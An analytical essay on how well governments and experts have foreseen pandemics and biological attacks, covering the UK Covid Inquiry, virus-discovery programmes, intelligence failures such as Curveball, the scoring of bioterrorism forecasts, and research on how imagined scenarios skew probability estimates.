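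Officials had also assumed that basic contact tracing would control the new disease, but left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because their effect was hard to predict. As a result, nobody seriously considered a new disease that spread as widely as influenza and that the government would try to stop by tracing contacts.

The small numbers were based on SARS, a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people worldwide in 2002–2003. In 2013 a committee of experts had told the health department that another outbreak of a new disease was likely, but that they could not estimate its likelihood or impact more precisely. The department used SARS as its only model anyway, which Hallett calls a significant error. The risk assessments repeatedly stated that Britain had a national plan for SARS. The Inquiry asked for it, received only interim plans from two health agencies, and was not satisfied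 that a national plan had ever existed.

Hallett found five flaws in the assessments. Officials relied on one pandemic scenario, planned more to cope with a disease than to prevent its spread, overlooked how one emergency can set off others, paid too little attention to long-term risks and vulnerable people, and failed to connect the risks to what the country could do about them.

### Whether Covid-19 was foreseeable

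Hallett concluded that a coronavirus outbreak on the scale of a pandemic was foreseeable, because SARS and MERS, a related disease first identified in 2012, had shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks. She rejected the claim, made to the Inquiry by several witnesses and government departments, that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have foreseen it. Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness on disease surveillance, said that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020. The "Russian flu" of 1889 may have been an earlier one, since researchers are unsure whether influenza or a coronavirus caused it.

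Scientists also gave general warnings. On 6 November 2019, Bedford, Farrar and colleagues warned in *A new twenty-first century science for effective epidemic response* that epidemics would become more frequent and harder to contain. Doctors in Wuhan noticed a cluster of unexplained pneumonia less than two months later.

This is easier to see in hindsight. SARS and MERS had each killed fewer than 1,000 people, and someone could reasonably have concluded that new coronaviruses cause frightening outbreaks that health workers can contain. But SARS was containable because few people had it without symptoms, so health workers could find most cases. Planners could have asked what would happen if the next coronavirus infected many people without causing symptoms, even if they knew nothing else about it. Hallett's finding is convincing if it means that planners should have considered this possibility,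 but less so if it means that they should have expected it. Hallett doesn't go that far, and the report accepts that nobody could have expected the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown pathogen on this scale.

Hallett recommended that the UK's governments stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including ways of preventing an emergency and the effects of several risks at once. Katharine Hammond, who from 2016 to 2020 ran the Cabinet Office unit responsible for the assessments, had told the Inquiry that the unit lacked the capacity to plan for multiple pandemic scenarios. Limited capacity is a fair reason not to plan for dozens of scenarios, but adding even one for a pandemic other than influenza would have exposed the gap in planning. The 2022 assessment included more general pandemic scenarios.

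The Inquiry also agreed with the Royal Academy of Engineering that likelihood should count for less when setting priorities, because it is hard to estimate and unlikely disasters also need plans. But people can imagine any number of unlikely disasters, so officials still need some way to choose among them.

### The 2009 pandemic

In 2009 planners were right to expect influenza but wrong about the strain, the place and the severity. Hallett gives an estimate of 284,000 deaths worldwide, about 15 times the official count of 18,449. She says the effect was much smaller than that of a typical influenza season. The UK officially recorded 457 deaths.

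In her 2010 review of the British response to a pandemic that turned out much milder than planned for, Deirdre Hine reported unease that people might mistake the reasonable worst case for a prediction. Officials kept the method, and the mild pandemic did not lead them to plan for a wider range of scenarios. Four years later, their only pandemic scenario was still an influenza that killed 750,000 people.

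### Should scientists catalogue animal viruses?

If most pandemics begin with an animal virus, one way to foresee them is to find the viruses first. USAID, the US government's foreign aid agency, ran a programme called PREDICT for about a decade to look for dangerous viruses in wildlife. The Global Virome Project, which scientists set up in 2016, had the larger aim of identifying 99% of the animal viruses that could cause epidemics in people. Its supporters hoped a catalogue would help them predict and prevent outbreaks.

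Holmes, Rambaut and Andersen (2018) summed up the opposing view in their title, "Pandemics: spend on surveillance, not prediction". Geoghegan and Holmes (2017) had already made the case in detail in *Predicting virus emergence amid evolutionary noise*. They calculate that if each of the world's 8.7 million species of animals, plants and other complex organisms has ten viruses of its own, there are 87 million viruses to find. At the time, scientists had officially recognised 4,404.

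The 87 million figure overstates the task because it includes the viruses of insects and plants, few of which threaten people. Estimates for the relevant viruses are much smaller, but they vary widely. Hallett cites about 750,000 viruses in mammals and birds that might be able to infect people, while *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?* (Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes, 2021) cites an estimate of 10,000 in mammals. Even 10,000 is too many to study closely, and scientists would still have to work out which could spread from person to person.

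A virus's genes alone are not enough to predict how widely it will spread. In the early 2000s an influenza virus jumped from horses to dogs in the United States. It was well adapted to dogs and spread easily in animal shelters, where most dogs caught it soon after arriving. But it never took hold among pets, probably because they don't meet enough other dogs. A laboratory test could have shown that the virus can infect dogs, but not that it would stay in shelters.

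Geoghegan and Holmes also point out that Ebola and Zika were already in the catalogue. Scientists had known of Zika since the 1940s and thought both viruses caused only limited outbreaks. The epidemics of the mid-2010s "stunned even seasoned public health officials", as Nuzzo (2016) put it in *Pandemic*. Attempts to predict where new diseases will emerge have done little better. Maps of likely "hotspots" showed Mexico and Saudi Arabia as low-risk areas, but the 2009 influenza then emerged in Mexico and MERS in Saudi Arabia.

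Another problem with ranking viruses by danger is that scientists have mostly studied the ones that make people or valuable animals ill. Wille and colleagues compared the viruses known in 2008 with those known in 2020. The number found in fish had grown tenfold, and the share that cause disease had fallen from about 90% to under 20%, because researchers had begun to test healthy fish. Wille and colleagues suspect that many rankings of risky animals mainly show which animals scientists have studied most.

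*Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences* (2021) provides the best evidence that some prediction is possible. It found that a virus's genome alone reveals a surprising amount about whether the virus can infect people. It also found that the intuitive approach, worrying most about close relatives of known human viruses, sometimes did worse than random guessing. But many viruses that can infect people never cause a pandemic. H5N1 bird flu, for example, had infected people repeatedly by 2017 without evolving to spread steadily among them.

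*Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province*, a 2026 survey of wild animals in southern China, illustrates how hard such predictions are to use. A ranking tool assigned the highest risk to a new anellovirus that is only distantly related to those that infect people. Anelloviruses are widespread in humans, and scientists have not shown that they cause any disease. The new virus may be an overlooked danger, or it may be one that could infect people harmlessly. The researchers describe such tools as preliminary.

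Holmes and his colleagues would instead watch the places where people and animals mix, to catch an outbreak early. This requires less foresight, but Hallett notes that closer surveillance produces more false alarms, which can make people ignore real ones, and that countries have little incentive to report outbreaks that may hurt their trade.

### What happened to the programmes

In October 2021 USAID launched DEEP VZN, a $125 million successor to PREDICT. Two months later, two White House biosecurity officials privately advised the agency's head to shut it down, and other critics warned that it could accidentally start a pandemic. According to BMJ Group, USAID quietly told Senate staff in July 2023 that it was ending the programme, and later cited "the relative risks and impact of our programming". Fronteras Desk reported in *USAID virus monitoring program gets canceled* that the team had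 received about 10% of the money and had not begun fieldwork. A project meant to prevent natural pandemics thus ended partly because people feared it might cause one. Critics had mostly attacked its safety, so its end does not show that they had won the argument about prediction.

Surveillance did not receive the funding that virus discovery lost. USAID spent about $900 million on laboratories and emergency response in 2023, and The Boston Globe's *How foreign aid cuts are setting the stage for future outbreaks* described how the US government's 2025 aid cuts affected that work too. Scientific American reported that in the same period the US National Institutes of Health ended a $577 million programme to develop drugs against the Covid-19 virus and six other types of virus. Some of that work was on drugs effective against several types of virus.

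### Disease X

WHO's list of priority diseases includes a placeholder, Disease X, to account for uncertainty about which pathogen will cause the next pandemic. As of June 2024, the list also included Ebola, MERS, SARS, Zika and several other diseases. Hallett's definition of Disease X covers a new pathogen "whatever its origins", so it could come from an animal, a laboratory accident or a deliberate release.

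The purpose of the Disease X label is to encourage flexible preparations, such as vaccine methods that scientists can quickly adapt. It deserves no credit as a prediction, because any new pathogen would fit it. Hallett writes that Covid-19 was a Disease X when it emerged. That is correct by the definition, but the virus was less unfamiliar than the label suggests, because it was closely related to the one that causes SARS. The label also does not cover known diseases that behave in new ways, as Ebola and Zika did.

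### How big the advantage is

The frequency of natural pandemics is easier to estimate than that of deliberate ones. Estimates for a pandemic as intense as that of 1918 range from once in 235 years to once in about 1,200, depending on the method and the death toll. Even with that uncertainty, a factor of about five, they can help a government decide roughly how much to spend. No deliberate pandemic is on record, so the historical data can barely distinguish a rate of one a century from one in 10,000 years.

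Past pandemics help only a little in predicting which pathogen will cause the next one. Every respiratory pandemic since 1889 seems to have come from influenza or a coronavirus. But HIV, which is in neither family, has killed 40 million people, and an attacker could study the defences and choose a different pathogen. Knowing the likely families is also not enough. Before 2020, British officials included both influenza and coronaviruses in their risk assessments, but envisaged a pandemic only from influenza.

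## Past assessments of biological attack and how they turned out

Biological attacks are too rare to give analysts a useful base rate. But analysts have been assessing the threat for decades, long enough to compare some of their judgements with what happened. They have both underestimated and overestimated it. Western governments missed most of a vast Soviet biological weapons programme, and some of them later went to war partly because they wrongly believed Iraq had biological weapons laboratories.

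### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then expanded its own programme. It hid much of the work in institutes that seemed to do civilian research. Western officials knew something was wrong, and in 1980 the US government publicly asked whether anthrax deaths in the Soviet Union the previous year had come from a weapons accident. The Soviet authorities blamed tainted meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation believable.

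Tens of thousands of people had worked in the programme, but Western governments began to learn its scale only in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain and described the network his institute belonged to. Ken Alibek, the network's former second in command, moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed Pasechnik's account.

Part of the explanation is that biological work is easy to hide. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a laboratory that makes vaccines looks much like one that makes weapons. *World at Risk* (2008), a report to the US president and Congress by the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism, gives this as the reason ordinary methods of checking compliance do not work for the treaty, and adds that serious violations "went undetected for years". The United States had also given up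 its own biological weapons in 1969, partly because officials doubted their military value, and it was easy to assume that Soviet leaders shared those doubts.

American officials may have been overestimating other countries at the same time. They said that four states had offensive programmes in 1972, ten in 1989 and thirteen in 2001. Milton Leitenberg, an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland, argues in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of Bioterrorism* (2009) that the true number from the early 1970s to 1989 was probably four or five, and that the reported growth never took place. He bases this mainly on later US assessments, which removed several countries from the list and became much vaguer about the rest. He may be right, but the vagueness began around 2003, when analysts were about to be embarrassed over Iraq, so some of it may reflect caution more than better information.

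### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a wealthy Japanese cult whose members included trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons between 1990 and 1993. According to MIT Technology Review, it carried out several attacks in 1993 without killing anyone. That summer, people living near one of its buildings in Tokyo complained of a foul smell. Local officials took samples but did not find out what the cult was doing, and scientists identified the cause only years later.

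The cult then turned to sarin, a chemical nerve agent. In June 1994 it released sarin in Matsumoto and killed eight people. The police first suspected a local man whose wife was among the victims. By early 1995 they suspected the cult and were planning to raid it, but in March it attacked the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. American intelligence agencies had not been following the cult.

The Japanese police failed to imagine that a religious group might make a nerve agent, because none was known to have done so before. They therefore had little reason to connect the complaints, the strange smell and the mass poisoning they knew about. They were also wary of investigating religious organisations, which had strong legal protection.

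Sceptics nevertheless cite Aum as evidence that the threat is exaggerated, because its biological weapons failed even though it had money, scientists and years without serious interference. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation uses the case to argue that threat assessments have routinely ignored how hard such weapons are to make and use. An analyst in 1990 could have correctly warned that a cult might try to make biological weapons and still have been wrong to predict mass death from them.

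The anthrax letters of 2001 were a different kind of surprise, because the suspected attacker worked for the US government on defence against such attacks. Official warnings had mostly concerned international terrorist groups, and some experts quickly blamed al-Qaeda. In 2008 the FBI announced that the culprit was Bruce Ivins, who had worked for 27 years at the US Army's main laboratory for defence against infectious diseases. Ivins died before he could stand trial, so no court has tested the case.

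### The Iraqi mobile laboratories

American intelligence analysts at first underestimated Iraq's biological weapons programme and later overestimated it. Before the 1991 Gulf War, they thought Iraq might have produced up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995, after United Nations inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with evidence and Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected, Iraq admitted to producing about thirty times as much. Analysts concluded that Iraq was good at hiding weapons and that they had been too trusting.

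In 2000 the United States began to receive reports from an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. The reports came through a foreign intelligence service that would not let American officers question him. In December 2000, American analysts still wrote that they could not confirm that Iraq had produced biological agents. By September 2001 the US Defense Intelligence Agency had circulated almost 100 of his reports. In October 2002 analysts stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and Curveball was the main reason for the change.

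The 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq attributed its claim about mobile biological weapons laboratories to several sources, but nearly all the information came from one defector, code-named Curveball. The others had supplied one report each. One of them was a known fabricator whose report nobody had withdrawn, and another later took back his story.

In February 2003, Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, told the United Nations that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. Documents collected by the National Security Archive show that both major official inquiries traced his claim mainly to an informant known as Curveball. After the invasion, investigators found no such laboratories. Two trailers first thought to be mobile laboratories were almost certainly built to make hydrogen. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'*, Curveball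 was not in Iraq at some of the times when he claimed to have worked on weapons there.

*'Iraqi Winnebagos™ of death'* (Vogel, 2008) attributes analysts' mistaken belief in Curveball's story to "anticipatory assumptions and communication techniques". Kathleen Vogel, a biochemist who studies how intelligence analysts work, means partly that they expected Iraq to put its laboratories on wheels because inspectors had been searching buildings. A CIA weapons analyst later described Curveball's story as logical for the same reason.

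Expectations also affected how analysts treated contrary evidence. When satellite images showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the trailers used, analysts suggested it might be a temporary structure put up to deceive them. Inspectors had searched for mobile laboratories for years without success, and the CIA told a senior official that this showed how well hidden they were. The Arms Control Association reports that official investigators blamed the presumption that Iraq was concealing weapons. Once analysts had adopted it, they did not count a failed search as evidence against it.

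Powell showed the Security Council detailed drawings of the laboratories, which made it look as if someone had seen them. Leitenberg investigated the basis for the drawings, and the Federation of American Scientists published his conclusion that they were "self-imagined". A CIA memorandum from December 2002 had listed several reasons to trust Curveball, including that American contractors had built a working replica of his design, but Leitenberg found no sign that anyone had built one.

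Vogel's later book, *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013), compares this case with American assessments of Soviet anthrax weapons and of two genetic experiments, and finds that social and political factors influenced all of them. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science*, argues that analysts pay too much attention to technical details and too little to tacit knowledge and the people doing the work.

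In December 2002, CIA officials argued over whether to trust Curveball. One officer doubted him because he had been more helpful when he needed help with resettlement, his information had improved suspiciously over time, and nobody at the agency had been able to vet him. A weapons analyst defended him because his descriptions were detailed and technically accurate. The official who called the meeting sided with the analyst, whom he considered the expert on the case. But technical accuracy showed only that the kind of laboratory he described could exist, and a competent chemical engineer could have invented the description.

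No simple rule would have prevented both the mistake about Iraq and the one about the Soviet Union. Pasechnik was also a lone defector with an alarming story about a hidden programme, and he was telling the truth. An agency that always distrusted such people would have avoided the error over Iraq but would have kept underestimating the Soviet Union. The important difference is that British officers could question Pasechnik themselves, and a second senior insider later confirmed his account.

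### Three forecasts with deadlines

Most warnings about biological attack have no date or probability, so nobody can score them. Three American forecasts were specific enough to score, and their deadlines have passed.

The oldest of these assessments is a survey of specialists on weapons of mass destruction that Senator Richard Lugar conducted in 2004 and 2005. Booker, Baxter and Scouras re-examined the survey for the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2024). Lugar's staff approached 132 people, and 85 replied. Of these, 79 estimated the probability of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" within ten years. Their median estimate was 20% and their mean was 32.6%, with answers from 0 to 100%. No such attack occurred.

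The December 2008 commission report *World at Risk* said that unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency", a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. It said terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

It was also unclear what would count as an attack. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said a month later that the prediction depended on a government estimate under which a single letter that killed one or several people would be enough, according to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*. Few readers would have had such a small attack in mind. *Gauging the Risk from Bioterrorism* (Mauroni, 2014) found that there had been only hoaxes and a few abortive attempts to use the poison ricin by the deadline. Mauroni, who directed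 the US Air Force's centre for countering weapons of mass destruction, did not use the FBI's definition of such weapons, which is broad enough to include ordinary explosives.

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 59 specialists, including current and former US officials. According to *Risk* (2015), a summary by the news site Ars Technica, the survey asked how likely it was that a large-scale biological weapons attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The experts saw each other's anonymous answers and could revise their own. Their final answers still ranged from 1% to 100%, with a mean of 57.5%. Those with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers tended to give higher estimates than younger people.

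| Forecast | Event | Deadline | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lugar survey | Major biological terrorist attack with numerous deaths | 2015 | Median 20%, mean 32.6% | None |
| *World at Risk* | Terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction | End of 2013 | Over 50%, unless the world acted | None, on any ordinary definition |
| Boddie and colleagues | Biological attack affecting at least 100 people | 2025 | Mean 57.5% | None publicly known |

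The last outcome is the least certain. Second Thoughts' *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the 2001 letters. But an attack could affect 100 people without killing any of them, as the 1984 salad-bar attack in Oregon did. Investigators first blamed that outbreak on restaurant workers' hygiene and learned that it was deliberate only about a year later. An attack between 2015 and 2025 could also have been mistaken for ordinary food poisoning, though there is no evidence that this happened. The word "affecting" is also ambiguous, because it could include hundreds of people in a building closed by a threatening letter. If it means making people ill, no known event from those years qualifies.

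The Oregon attack would have qualified, so it offers a rough check on the experts' mean of 57.5%. One such attack in the 35 years from 1980 to 2015 implies a 25% chance of at least one in the next ten. Counting from 1945 lowers this to 13%. Both figures are well below the experts' mean, but they rest on a single event, and a standard 95% interval around the 25% figure runs from under 1% to about 80%. The experts could have had good reasons to go higher, but some of them must have been badly wrong, because their estimates included both 1% and 100%.

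### What the critics say

Booker and colleagues object first to how people have used the Lugar survey. Lugar wrote that it was not a scientific poll, and his staff had picked respondents they knew. He meant it to draw attention to the spread of dangerous weapons. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey, of which 105 used or mentioned the results without real criticism. Of the 94 that quoted figures, only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied, which was arguably the most important result.

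The survey did not ask the experts to explain their answers or to give a range, so nobody can tell why they disagreed. Booker and colleagues estimated the individual answers from the published charts, which covered nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks over five and ten years. The type of weapon and the length of time together explained only 8% of the variation in answers. About 12% of all answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges. Many of the answers in the 50% to 59% range were probably exactly 50%, which can mean either that the expert thought an attack was as likely as not or that they had no idea. Including the "no idea" answers in an average raises the mean for a rare event.

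Lugar also wrote that the combined risk of the four types of attack was as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten. Booker and colleagues could not tell where these figures came from. They probably came from the medians, which imply a 48% chance of at least one attack in five years and a 67% chance in ten if the four risks are independent. The risks are probably not independent, because a group that can carry out one kind of attack may be more likely to manage another.

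Booker and colleagues are less convincing when they say that the lack of attacks shows the experts predicted poorly. If the mean five-year estimate for a biological attack, 19.7%, was correct for each of the three five-year periods between 2005 and 2020, there was a 52% chance that all three would pass without an attack. Booker and colleagues calculate a similar figure and conclude that the experts did no better than a coin flip. But when a forecast gives about even odds to what happened, the outcome is hardly evidence against it.

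Leitenberg's more basic complaint is that officials confuse vulnerability with threat. A city can be vulnerable to a biological attack even when nobody has the means and intent to carry one out. In 2008 an official at the US Department of Homeland Security told Congress that he would illustrate "the current biological threat environment" by describing what an attack might do to the city of Providence. Leitenberg replies that the effects of a hypothetical attack are not evidence that anyone had such a weapon. *World at Risk* itself accepted that terrorists' biological capabilities were rudimentary. Leitenberg also argues that exercises in which officials act out an attack make one seem more likely.

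Leitenberg rejects the proposal, discussed above, that the department should model an intelligent adversary who adapts to defences. He thinks this credits terrorists with abilities that no known group had, which was fair for the groups known in 2009. But he also calls the sender of the anthrax letters an intelligent and adaptive adversary. So such people do exist, and the analysts' mistake was to look for them only in terrorist groups.

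Leitenberg has collected failed predictions going back to 1961, when a magazine writer declared that, barring a miracle, nuclear, chemical, biological or radiological warfare would devastate the United States by 1980. In 2005 Senator Bill Frist called a biological attack within ten years "inevitable". Both were wrong. But it would be just as easy to collect failed reassurances, such as the belief that the Soviet Union was complying with the Biological Weapons Convention.

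### What a quiet decade proves

A decade without an attack is only weak evidence against the higher forecasts. One can compare two forecasts by dividing the probabilities they implied for what happened. A forecast that put the chance of an attack during the decade at 2% implied a 98% chance of no attack, and a forecast of 20% implied an 80% chance. Dividing 0.98 by 0.80 gives about 1.2, so the absence of an attack favours the lower forecast by only about 1.2 to 1.

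| Forecast of an attack within ten years | Chance it gave to a quiet decade | Evidence in favour of a 2% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (Lugar median) | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 32.6% (Lugar mean) | 67.4% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 57.5% (Boddie mean) | 42.5% | 2.3 to 1 |
| 100% | 0% | Decisive |

Suppose someone in 2005 thought the 2% and 20% forecasts equally likely to be right. After ten years without an attack, they should put the odds at 55 to 45 in favour of the lower one. To favour it by 20 to 1, they would need about 150 years without an attack, assuming the risk stayed the same. They would need only four decades to favour the 2% forecast by that much over one of 57.5%. The people who answered 100% were certainly wrong, but those who answered 0% were not necessarily right, because an attack may have been quite possible even though none happened.

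Several forecasts together provide a better test than one. If the Lugar and Boddie means were both correct, the chance that both decades would pass without an attack of the kind forecast was about 29%. If the chance of an attack had been 2% in each decade, that figure would have been 96%. The absence of attacks therefore favours the low forecasts by a little over 3 to 1. This is a real reason to suspect that these experts overestimated the danger, but it is far from proof. *World at Risk* adds little because its five years overlap with Lugar's ten and its forecast was conditional.

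None of the three forecasts was about a pandemic, so they bear on one only indirectly. A deliberate pandemic would also be a biological attack affecting at least 100 people, so it cannot be more likely than such attacks in general. But most attacks of that size would be far easier than starting a pandemic, and their absence is little evidence of how often a rare, very capable attacker might appear. Outcomes will be an even weaker check on current forecasts such as those in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which concern epidemics that kill more than 100,000 people. Ten years without such an epidemic would be only about 1.1 times as likely if the yearly risk were 0.1% as if it were 1%.

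### Whether the warnings prevented attacks

People who warned of biological attacks can reply that the attacks did not happen because governments heeded the warnings, spent money on defence and pursued terrorists. A forecast of this kind can be correct when made and then fail because people acted on it.

There is some evidence that governments interrupted at least one attempt. Al-Qaeda began trying to develop a biological weapon in Afghanistan in 1997 and continued until allied forces raided its facilities in December 2001. Leitenberg knew of no sign that the group had resumed the work. But the war had begun for other reasons, and the project was already failing. Mauroni doubts that sound policy explains the quiet years up to 2013. He allows that the campaign against al-Qaeda may have disrupted some groups' plans, but thinks the groups may also never have been very interested or capable.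 The second explanation would fit Transformer's observation that attacks remain extremely rare even though American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year.

Warnings can also encourage attacks. In *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Leitenberg quotes a 1999 message in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's second-in-command, wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them". Leitenberg concludes that American warnings provoked al-Qaeda's programme. The message is good evidence that the warnings aroused the group's interest, but it is only one message and does not show that al-Qaeda would never have had the idea by itself.

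Spending on biodefence can itself create risk by giving more people access to dangerous pathogens. Leitenberg estimates that perhaps several hundred people in the United States had worked with the most closely regulated pathogens and toxins before 2001. By August 2008, 14,797 people had permission to do so. If Ivins was guilty, someone with this kind of access carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

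The claim that warnings prevented attacks can be partly tested. If prevention explains the lack of attacks, court records and declassified intelligence should contain plots that governments stopped, and captured documents should show groups giving up because of particular defences. Researchers could also compare countries that tightened their controls with countries that did not. *World at Risk* was about an attack anywhere in the world, so better security in American laboratories cannot be the whole explanation. If measures aimed at biological weapons worked, biological plots should also have declined more than chemical ones, which the same police forces were trying to stop.

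These tests would miss anyone who gave up without leaving a trace, and there may be too few plots to give a firm result. If attacks happened twice a century on average without any new measures, there would still be a 67% chance of seeing none in 20 years.

Forecasters could make the question easier to settle by giving two probabilities in advance, one if governments adopt a named set of measures and one if they do not. *World at Risk* did part of this by listing the measures its commissioners wanted. In January 2010 the commissioners gave the US government an F for its ability to respond quickly to a biological attack. By their own grading, the government had not done everything they thought necessary, yet no attack had occurred by the end of 2013. But a quick response mainly saves lives after an attack, so the failing grade does not rule out that other measures prevented one.

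## How imagined scenarios affect judgements of likelihood

Warnings about biological attacks often include a story, such as one about a cult that recruits a virologist. Many reassurances do too, such as one about an amateur who gives up after months of failed experiments. Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how stories change people's estimates of likelihood. They mostly asked about events such as elections, floods and cars failing to start, so the results apply to engineered pandemics only by analogy. But the results help explain how the same analyst can exaggerate one danger and overlook another.

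### Detailed stories seem likelier

In July 1982, 115 people, most of them professional analysts, answered questions about the following year at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend relations. The suspension must be at least as likely as the invasion and suspension together, since it could also happen without an invasion. But *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports average estimates of 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

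They found the same pattern among 245 Canadian students. One group estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people. A separate group estimated a 3.1% chance of a California earthquake causing such a flood.

The chance that a cause and its effect both happen is the chance of the cause multiplied by the chance of the effect given that cause. Tversky and Kahneman think people find it more natural to judge the chance of the effect given the cause than the chance of both. Once people picture an earthquake causing a flood, the flood seems quite likely, and they don't lower their estimate enough to allow for the earthquake not happening. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy.

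Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version of the question, so no individual forecaster was inconsistent. The gap between 0.14% and 0.47% matters for a rare catastrophe, though it may look small, because a government that weighs costs against benefits could justify spending about three times as much to prevent something about three times as likely.

Some psychologists have argued that the conjunction fallacy is a misunderstanding of words such as "and". Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, tested this by repeating an earlier experiment with 1,032 people. Participants read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. One group estimated that 10 in 100 people like her were bank tellers, on average, while another estimated that 19 in 100 were bank tellers and feminists.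 A clearer wording, "bank tellers and are feminists", made almost no difference. But the effect did not appear for a second character, a rebellious college dropout called James. Participants estimated that 18 in 100 men like him were Republicans, and that 15 in 100 were Republicans and artists. So the fallacy is real, but not every added detail produces it. Because the replication used character sketches, it does not show how large the effect on forecasts would be today.

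Changing how a question is asked can reduce errors in judging likelihood. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is impossible because that group is part of the first. When other students were asked how many of 100 men were in each group, only 25% made this mistake. The share was 11% among students who first estimated how many of the 100 men were over 55. Someone presenting a pandemic scenario could similarly ask for the probability of the outcome alone, and of each part of the story, before telling the whole story.

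### Picturing an event

People can also change their own estimate of an event's likelihood by imagining it, without learning anything new. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978), 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning the coming US presidential election. Those who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than the others did.

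The experiment closest to the subject of pandemics used an invented disease. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012, first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues gave some students familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Students who imagined having the disease with familiar symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than students who only read about it. Imagining the disease with the hard-to-picture symptoms made catching it seem less likely. People apparently judge something to be more probable when it is easier to picture. If so, asking officials to imagine an unfamiliar threat could make them dismiss it, unless someone helps them picture it.

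Experts also tend to judge outcomes more likely after imagining them. In Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political forecasting, specialists worked through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. They raised their estimates for so many different outcomes that the probabilities added up to well over 100%. The more open-minded specialists, who were otherwise the better forecasters, made this mistake more than the others did. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, wrote in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* (1999) that analysts at the agency who used special techniques to examine an unlikely event usually ended up taking it a little more seriously.

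Raising an estimate after imagining a scenario need not be a mistake. An analyst who has never thought about an event may have underestimated its probability, and working through it may uncover real reasons to raise the estimate. The experiments by Carroll and Sherman largely rule out this explanation, because the students had little to discover. With the CIA analysts, nobody can tell how much of the change came from better reasoning and how much from familiarity.

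Public debate may work in a similar way. In the 1970s, biologists warned that recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, might accidentally create dangerous ones. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, write that leaders in the field soon regretted raising the subject. The paper quotes a commentator who recalled that the scariest scenarios got the most publicity and that people forgot the dangers were hypothetical. This is one observer's account, not a measurement, but it fits the experiments.

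Imagination can also make estimates more accurate if people are told the facts afterwards. *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* (2021) describes research by Alyssa Sinclair and colleagues, who asked Americans to imagine a scenario involving Covid-19 and estimate the risk of meeting an infected person locally, then told them the actual risk. People who had guessed badly adjusted their views, and imagining the scenario first strengthened this effect. Nobody can supply the actual figure for AI-enabled pandemics, so imagined scenarios affect people's estimates without any correction.

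### What people leave out

Analysts often use a diagram called a fault tree to break a danger down into its possible causes. In 1978 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when some causes are missing. They showed students a tree of reasons why a car might not start, with six main branches (such as the battery and the fuel system) and a seventh for all other problems. The students estimated what share of failures each branch accounted for. Other students saw a tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and mischief. This second group should have added the share for those three branches to "all other problems". The researchers also ran the experiment with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years' experience.

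| Share of failures put down to "all other problems" | Students | Mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| With the full tree | 7.8% | 6.0% |
| With three branches missing | 14.0% | 21.5% |
| What it should have been with three missing | 46.8% | 44.1% |

Students who saw the shorter tree assigned most of the omitted causes' share of failures to the causes still listed. They blamed the battery for 43% of failures, compared with 26% among students who saw the full tree. In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car was less likely to fail at all.

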